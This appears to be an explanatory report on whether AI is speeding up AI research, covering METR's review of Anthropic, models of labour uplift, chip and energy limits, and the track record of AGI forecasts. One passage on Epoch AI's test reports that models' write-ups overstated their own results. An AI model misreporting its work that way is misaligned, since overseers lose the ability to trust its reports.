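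Outsiders can't check the 80% because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up its competitors. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic.

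Anthropic has reasons to want both a high figure and a low one. It was preparing to go public, and a company that improves its products twice as fast is worth more. But its safety policy sets a threshold at which AI has doubled the pace of progress, and crossing it is awkward. In August its public risk report said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold in July. The risk report is the only case where outsiders could compare Anthropic's public account with its private one, and the public account was more cautious.

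### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much more in three steps. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

The first step is to separate the contribution of algorithms from that of chips. A model's capability depends on how much computing went into its training and how efficiently the algorithms used it. Suppose each source used to contribute one unit of progress a year, and total progress then doubled from two units to four. METR found that training compute wasn't growing faster, so it still contributes one unit. Algorithms must contribute the other three, which means they have to improve three times as fast as before. If algorithms had supplied two-thirds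 of the old progress instead of half, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, partly because AI may not be responsible for all of the speed-up.

In the second step she asks how much more labour this requires. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so labour is only one input. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

pace of algorithmic progress = labour^0.5 × experiment computing^0.5.

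If computing power for experiments stays on its previous trend, the labour needed rises with the square of the desired speed-up, so the low-end speed-up of 2 times requires 4 times as much labour and the high-end speed-up of 3 times requires 9 times as much.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Researchers make the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work. Hiring and new chips used to make up for this, so progress stayed steady. When progress speeds up, the easy ideas run out sooner, but the company still hires at about the old rate, so AI has to make up a growing shortfall.

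Suppose, for illustration, that a year's progress at the old pace doubles the research input (labour and computing together) needed for the next. Because labour counts for only half of that input, raising the input by a given factor through labour alone takes the square of that factor. A company that doubles its rate of algorithmic progress therefore needs a labour uplift of 2², or 4x, at first. After six months it has made a full year's progress at the old pace, so it needs four times its original input, doubled once for the faster pace and again for the harder research. Ordinary growth has supplied a factor of √2, and AI has to supply the remaining 4 ÷ √2 ≈ 2.8. That takes a labour uplift of 2.8², or about 8x.

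Cotra's own estimate for today is about 10x, though she calls it very uncertain. She means that each researcher would do everything ten times as fast, including reading, thinking and talking to colleagues. That is a much bigger boost than giving each researcher nine assistants, who would need briefing and would get in one another's way.

She notes that 10x is close to the 12x Anthropic's staff reported in October. The match is weak confirmation, since staff answered with emoji votes in a chat program and METR treated the answers as very loose evidence.

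The table repeats the calculation, without the third step, for different measurements of the overall pace. This assumes that algorithms and training compute contributed equally in the past and that AI causes the whole speed-up.

| Overall pace | Pace of algorithmic progress | Labour uplift if experiment computing stays on its old path | Labour uplift if experiment computing rises by the same factor |
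|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.6x | 2.6x | 1.6x |
| 1.4x | 1.8x | 3.2x | 1.8x |
| 2x | 3x | 9x | 3x |
| 3x | 5x | 25x | 5x |

Cotra's result depends most on the measured pace, because the second step squares any error in the first. METR would not have been surprised by a pace of 1.3x or 3x, which imply uplifts of 2.6x and 25x. The result also depends on the equal weights. Tripling algorithmic progress would take an uplift of 3^(1/0.7) ≈ 4.8x if labour had an exponent of 0.7, and about 39x if the exponent were 0.3.

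The last column shows that a labour uplift of 3x would be enough if Anthropic also gave its researchers three times as much computing for experiments as under the old trend.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that something like this probably happened. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing used to train models, which is a separate quantity. If AI lets staff try many more ideas, a sensible company will buy or free up chips to test them. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 and computing 0.45. If both triple,

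3^0.55 × 3^0.45 ≈ 1.83 × 1.64 ≈ 3,

and labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applied to METR's 80%, that leaves AI directly responsible for 0.55 × 80% = 44% of the acceleration.

This is a good argument about what a company would want to do, but it doesn't measure what Anthropic did. Chips get more expensive as a company buys them faster, and a chip moved to experiments can no longer serve customers. If Anthropic added less computing than Tadepalli supposes, AI deserves more of the credit. One could also credit AI with the whole increase, since the extra chips would have been of little use without it. The division still matters for a forecast, though, because the company can sustain the part that came from extra chips only as long as it keeps finding more of them.

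### Measuring the uplift directly

Other estimates of how much AI helps researchers are mostly well below 10x, but they are older. *My picture of the present in AI*, from early 2026, estimated that AI sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by about 1.4x at the start of the year and 1.6x a few months later. Respondents to a survey METR (2026) published in May reported a median gain of 1.4x to 2x in the value of their work and 3x in its speed. They expected the gain in value to reach 2.5x by March 2027. Anthropic suggested in April that its staff had become four times as productive, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a true 4x gain very unlikely.

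Self-reports are weak evidence of whether AI is speeding up its own development. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report from Anthropic and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence because the sample was small and the answer options were coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each of the company's engineers was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that eight times the code still implies more than twice the research output under every standard model he tried. His result holds only if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, a large assumption for code written by a model, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

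A randomised trial avoids both problems. For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster, and METR assigned each of them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight:

8 ÷ 4.4 ≈ 1.8x.

The 1.8x speedup is relative to working with an older model, Opus 4.6, not to working without AI. If Opus 4.6 already made people 1.5 times as fast, Fable 5 would make them 1.5 × 1.8 = 2.7 times as fast as they were without AI. The task also suits AI unusually well, because success can be measured with a clock. This was only a pilot, but repeating it with each new model could show whether the uplift is still growing, without relying on people's guesses about their own speed.

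### Can AI do the research itself?

So far AI has mostly helped people do research. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI. The researchers picked a training method that humans had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, and asked AI models that had never seen the paper to invent something as good. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method had raised a score from 40 to 60, the models' methods would have raised it to 43 and 40.4. The models' write-ups also overstated their results, which would be a serious fault in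 a system that has to decide what to try next from its own results.

Two newer models did better without fully matching the human method, but the method was already in their training data, so their results are weaker evidence that models can invent. This problem will recur because each new model is trained on more of the literature, and Epoch has to find a new discovery for each test. A single method is also a small sample, and most human researchers wouldn't match a hand-picked published success in a week either.

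In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The papers' original authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either research question, and the graders rejected the work on both. Authors may be hard on an approach that differs from their own, but they know the question better than any other judge.

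An AI system that was good at choosing experiments would be useful even if it couldn't invent new methods. If it needed only half as much computing as a human expert to reach the same conclusion, its lab would benefit as much as if it had twice as many chips. By Cotra's formula, algorithmic progress would then speed up by √2, or about 1.4x. Better experiments would therefore partly make up for a shortage of chips, the most obvious limit on how fast AI can speed up its own development.

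The failures in the two tests don't contradict METR's finding that progress has doubled. A company can move much faster when AI writes all the code and people supply the ideas. But this speedup has a limit, because people don't get better at coming up with ideas with each new model.

### Chips, energy and money

O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, objects that faster coding only shifts the bottleneck, and expects it to move to hardware and checking results. Suppose an idea takes four days to program and six days to test on a cluster of chips. An AI that programs instantly cuts the total from ten days to six, a 1.7x speed-up, and no further improvement in programming will reduce it.

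The example underestimates the pace if the company can run several tests at once or learn enough from smaller ones. Both are common, but running more tests at once takes more chips. Cotra's formula gives a faster pace than this example because it assumes extra labour can make up for missing computing without limit. Under her formula, a hundredfold labour uplift with no extra chips would give ten times the pace. If labour and computing are poor substitutes, the formula overstates what a very large uplift could achieve.

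Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. To match a tenfold labour uplift with ten times the experiment computing within a year, a company would therefore need its share of new chips to grow fourfold. One company might manage that by outbidding others or by moving chips from customers to research, but the whole industry couldn't.

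Energy supply takes even longer to expand. Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026 had 946 megawatts of power for its computers, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. Better algorithms reduce the power needed for a given result, but they don't shorten the wait for a power plant or a grid connection.

Revenue pays for the chips that produce better models, so it limits how long AI companies can keep buying more. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Growth sped up because Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year, became a larger part of the total. Todd left open whether Anthropic could keep growing that fast once it made up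 most of the total. No company can grow tenfold a year for long, because one with $50 billion in annual revenue would have $5 trillion two years later, about a sixth of the output of the United States. OpenAI's revenue has already levelled off. Fortune reported that it was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before.

METR nevertheless found nothing that would obviously stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that this finding covered limits on computing power and data. The finding matters because people who doubt short timelines often expect such a limit soon. But Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, and it applies to one well-funded company for twelve months. A company that can still buy or reassign chips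 may not notice a shortage that would hold back the industry in 2029. Deliberate pauses could also slow development, but those announced so far would delay it by only weeks.

### Would the acceleration compound?

A company that doubles its pace once and stays there reaches a milestone in half the remaining time, but if its pace keeps rising, it can get there much sooner. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The earlier dates that the AI Futures Project drew from METR's assessment also depend on the pace continuing to rise.

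Better models give researchers more help, but the remaining ideas get harder to find. The table shows three hypothetical cases in which the company starts at twice its old pace. An "old year" is the progress the company used to make in twelve months.

| After each old year of progress, the pace | Second old year takes | Progress in the first 12 months | Six old years take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by half | 4 months | 2.75 old years | 16 months |
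| Stays the same | 6 months | 2 old years | 36 months |
| Falls by a tenth | 6.7 months | 1.9 old years | 48 months |

In the first case, each year's work at the old pace takes two-thirds as long as the one before. Even an endless series of these times adds up to only 6 ÷ (1 − 2/3) = 18 months, so on paper progress becomes infinite by then. Something would stop it first, most likely the shortage of chips. In the other two cases progress doesn't explode, but the company still does six years' work in three or four years.

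METR's figures aren't enough to distinguish these cases. The 1.9x is an average for the year after October 2025, relative to the period before it, so it doesn't show whether the pace was still rising at the end of that year. Another year of data might not be enough either. In the first twelve months, the three cases give 2.75, 2 and 1.9 years of progress at the old pace, and METR's alternative analyses of a single year already ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x, which covers all three. Models are also nearing the top scores on Anthropic's benchmarks, which leaves little room to measure further improvement.

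Part of the recent gain could fade for reasons unrelated to automation, such as the limit on expanding reinforcement learning that *METR Time Horizons* expected. If progress stayed as fast after companies reached that limit, that would be stronger evidence that AI was driving the pace.

If each new model added at least as much speed as the last and arrived after a shorter interval, trials like METR's pilot would show this compounding sooner than benchmark scores would. A model that invented a training method as good as one it had never read about would be stronger evidence, because the supply of ideas would no longer depend on people. The most useful single number may be the amount of computing Anthropic devotes to experiments each quarter. If that has grown no faster than before, researchers aided by AI have doubled the company's progress with the chips they would have had anyway, and Cotra's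 10x is plausible. If it has tripled relative to the old trend, much of the acceleration came from buying more computing, which gets harder to repeat every year.

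## What forecasters predict and how well they have done

Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, but larger groups of forecasters put AGI decades later. Many of these groups have also made short-range predictions about AI, and enough of those can now be checked to show which way forecasters tend to err.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It also surveys the public and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on short-range questions, mostly about geopolitics and economics. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's dates for AGI.

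Under the panel's demanding definition, the system must be on the commercial market and must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. A system that beat nearly all programmers and accountants but only matched good lawyers wouldn't count, nor would a model that a company used only internally.

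The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, so summarizing it as "experts expect AGI by 2050" would overstate the forecast. Multiplying the probability given for 2050 by 0.8 accounts for that chance.

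| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches one half when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%. That is halfway between the experts' 50% and 75% points, so on a straight line between them the overall median is

2050 + 0.5 × 15 ≈ 2057.

This figure combines medians from separate answers, so it may not match any single expert's opinion. The superforecasters' overall median must be later than 2047. However, a one-in-five chance by 2039 does not amount to a prediction that AGI is far away.

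The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, before GPT-6 Astra, the Navier–Stokes proof and METR's assessment of Anthropic. LEAP's next wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, was about dangers such as cybercrime and catastrophes, so the AGI dates the panel gave in spring appear to be its latest.

A new wave of the survey might not give very different results. The panel also forecasts AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 7 is a "technology of the decade", like credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", like electricity. Over nine months of rapid progress in AI, the experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06.

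One of the spring forecasts was out of date almost at once. Experts predicted that the longest 80% time horizon METR would measure by the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours, and superforecasters predicted 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The median forecast for reaching a horizon of eight hours was 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters. Going from 3.1 hours to 8 takes about 1.4 doublings, so even at METR's older rate of one doubling every seven months, models would reach eight hours early in 2027.

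### Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (2026) sums up the results of the latest survey, run in December 2024, as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Forecasts had already moved earlier in previous surveys. The table gives the year by which researchers saw an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task. The figures come from AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) and, for 2023, from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

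| Survey | Even chance by | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

The forecast date barely changed over the first six years, then moved 12 years earlier in a single year. The obvious explanation is ChatGPT, which came out between the last two surveys.

The 2023 survey also asked some researchers when all occupations would become fully automatable. They gave an even chance by 2116, 69 years after the 2047 date for machines that beat people at every task. Occupations consist of tasks, so such machines could presumably do every occupation, and the date for occupations shouldn't be later. The answers may differ because people think of short exercises when they read "task" and of a nurse or a judge when they read "occupation". Either date could be quoted from the survey as the researchers' forecast for human-level AI.

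The published years also depend on how analysts process the answers. Each researcher gives three pairs of a year and a probability. An analyst then fits a curve to each researcher's answers and combines the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement.

More careful forecasters are inconsistent too. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament for 169 people, who worked in teams and could win prizes for good arguments. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that superforecasters expected "advanced AI" by 2060 and experts by 2046. The term meant a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test with a hostile judge, answer expert questions, solve interview-level programming problems and learn a particular Atari game quickly. In a survey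 after the tournament, about 26% of the superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070. Yet about 38% agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, by the end of 2072, and the two extra years can't account for the difference.

The superforecasters in that tournament also gave only a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. They stopped updating their forecasts a month before ChatGPT came out. By 2026, LEAP's superforecasters gave a median date of 2047 for a milestone that is harder in most respects, on the condition that AGI arrives this century.

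The experts' dates have moved less over a longer period. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), experts gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040–2050. After a decade in which AI learned to write, program and prove theorems, LEAP's experts give a conditional median at the late end of that range. LEAP's stricter definition partly explains why the dates have moved so little. Experts may also say "the middle of the century" when they simply mean that something will happen, but not soon.

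### Forecasts that were too slow

Benjamin Todd has argued since March 2025 that there is a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he joined the LEAP panel that August. In October 2026 he scored his own and others' forecasts against what had happened. The table gives his main comparisons, along with a coding forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

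| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | LEAP experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
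| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Effect on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: nothing large yet | Nothing large yet |

Todd was more optimistic about FrontierMath than most of the panel, but models still reached his 2030 range more than three years early. The coding result was less dramatic than it looks because, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out, the hard set had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% meant five right answers.

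Todd blames two mistakes for his underestimates of AI progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he forecast a rate between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misjudged how quickly test scores rise early on. Suppose a model's score rises from 2% to 4% in the first four months of a year. Adding two points every four months gives a forecast of 8% by the end of the year, but continued doubling gives 16%. The doubling has to stop before the score reaches 100%, but by then the model gets nearly everything on the test right.

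He seems to have overshot once, with a median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' combined revenue at the end of 2026.

The largest error was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, researchers gave a median year of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem of Millennium Prize rank. The Millennium problems are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize. OpenAI's model solved one of them, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, 28 years ahead of the median. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, was among the few who predicted such progress, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

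In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a year before the proof, experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Those who gave low figures often pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. That rate is a sensible starting point if the same kind of solver keeps working on the problems, but it is little guide to how a new kind would do. Others doubted that language models could have deep new ideas. Many also pointed out that the prize rules require at least two years of checking after publication, which made success by 2027 or 2030 almost impossible whatever AI could do, so the low figures partly reflect this waiting period.

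Forecasters who gave high figures often cited Demis Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were within "a year or year and a half" of solving one of the problems. The problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes. His estimate was off by about two months, but a rival company solved it. Forecasters who gave low figures tended to ignore his remark or dismiss it as corporate talk, which is usually reasonable.

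Some forecasters did well with much the same public information as those who underestimated AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same forecasters predicted 60% on OSWorld, a computer-use test, where the best model reached 72.6%, and were 20 points too low on Cybench, a hacking test. If both surveys counted FrontierMath scores in the same way, this group predicted the 2025 score almost exactly, while most of LEAP expected less than 32% a full year later.

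Experts as a group haven't always underestimated the pace of AI progress either. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 32 milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey against events up to 2023 and judged the researchers' predictions "just right" overall. Despite this record, the expected date for human-level AI changed a great deal. The same researchers gave 2061 as the date for machines that outperform people at everything, and by 2023 their colleagues' date was 14 years earlier.

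### Forecasts that came too early

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1985 computers still could not beat the world chess champion. People often cite his prediction as a warning against today's predictions, some of which are worded similarly.

Recent predictions that failed are easier to learn from. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven well-known forecasts. By September 2026 it had settled five, and four of them had failed:

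- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them.
- Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.
- Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in 2025.

The one success was Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

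The success rate of one in five is weak evidence that forecasters do badly, because the site picks the "loudest" predictions, and bold claims fail more often than modest ones. The sample is also only five predictions, and the site uses two AI models to confirm its verdicts.

Hinton's case is the most instructive because he predicted both what the software could do and what would happen to radiologists' jobs. The site graded the second prediction, which was plainly wrong, since the number of American radiologists grew 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. A hospital could own software that reads scans better than its staff and still need radiologists to talk to surgeons, perform procedures and take responsibility for the result.

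Altman and Amodei seem to have been early by a year or so, at least for AI companies. Hassabis found agents "genuinely useful" in the spring of 2026, and Amodei has since put the AI-written share of code at the leading companies at more than half, still well short of 90%. Todd's rule of thumb is that when a company leader says something will happen in six months, it takes six to 18. This rule should be used with care because it comes from predictions about a short period. A forecast for 2025 can't yet be more than a year late, whereas Simon's is more than forty years late. The rule also doesn't cover predictions that need a breakthrough.

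Even *AI 2027*, which many readers thought absurdly fast, overestimated the pace of progress by a fairly small factor. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised their estimate to about 75%. At that rate, a year of predicted progress takes 16 months. They were grading their own work, but anyone can easily check revenue, which the scenario underestimated. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

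### Why the errors differ

Benchmark scores tend to rise faster than someone thinking about AI's general usefulness would guess, because benchmarks mostly contain the kind of task that is easiest to train AI on. Jobs change more slowly because employers have to reorganise the work. The same pattern appeared before chatbots, in a forecasting tournament with cash prizes. Forecasters there underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power, research output and, to a lesser extent, economic measures, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation.

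Some economic measures also exceeded expectations. AI companies' revenue beat nearly every forecast, and workers used AI for more of their tasks than most forecasters predicted. Forecasters underestimated how quickly AI companies could build and sell products, while the predictions that came too early were mostly about AI replacing people.

Forecasters' good record on GDP and employment is less impressive than it seems. In most years, the economy grows about as fast as it did the year before, so someone who had never heard of AI would have made the same correct forecast. Forecasters will have shown skill only if they also predict the year when growth departs from this pattern.

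### From benchmarks to a date for AGI

If experts were far too slow about mathematics, perhaps one should move their AGI dates forward too. A rough calculation shows how much is at stake. Todd expected models to score 97% on FrontierMath around five years after he made his forecast, and they nearly did so in 13 months, about 4.5 times as fast. The LEAP experts' overall median of 2057 was 31 years away when they gave it. If they had misjudged AGI by the same factor, it would be about

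31 ÷ 4.5 ≈ 7 years away,

or in 2033. If they are as accurate about AGI as they were about GDP, 2057 stands.

Neither correction suits every expert, because the right one depends on why their date is late. Someone who expected AGI in 2060 because they thought language models couldn't have original ideas has lost their main reason and should move their date much earlier. There is much less evidence against the view of an expert who doubts that a model can learn a job over several months. LEAP's definition also makes the date depend on the occupation where AI improves most slowly. AI could master mathematics and programming in 2027 without bringing forward the year in which it beats the best tenth of social workers at 90% of their desk work.

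Anthropic's staff expect faster AI progress than the American public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. The gap on job tasks may partly reflect a real difference, since Anthropic's employees do more of the work that AI is good at. But the discovery question concerns the same event for both groups, so at least one of them is badly wrong. The staff see unreleased models, which should help them predict progress, but they also chose to work at a company whose leaders predict rapid progress, and they profit if those predictions come true.

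Surveys of researchers have a milder version of this problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that they may attract people who are optimistic about their field. LEAP avoids some of this bias by asking a mixed group, but only 63 of the 277 experts in its second wave were computer scientists. Superforecasters have a proven record only on questions that resolve within a year or two, and nobody has a record on thirty-year technology forecasts.

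Wording can mislead even when the forecasters are well chosen. LEAP once asked what percentage of its panel would, in 2030, pick "rapid progress" as the best description of events, and its report presented the average answer as the probability of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows that these are different quantities. An expert who is nearly certain that 30% of the panel will pick "rapid progress" should answer 30%, and so should one who thinks 30% is only the most likely share. LEAP corrected the text. Its AGI question does ask for a probability, but it is the probability that most panellists will agree AGI exists, which may happen some time after the system is built.

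At the other extreme, the investor Nathan Benaich ended the nine predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will grade it, since the report gives no definition. Benaich is stricter than most about grading. He counted two of his ten previous predictions as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, and he requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them. That rule doesn't help with "AGI 2027", which states no conditions. AGI had already arrived by the standard of Chen and colleagues when he made the prediction, while by LEAP's standard its arrival in 2027 would be extremely surprising.
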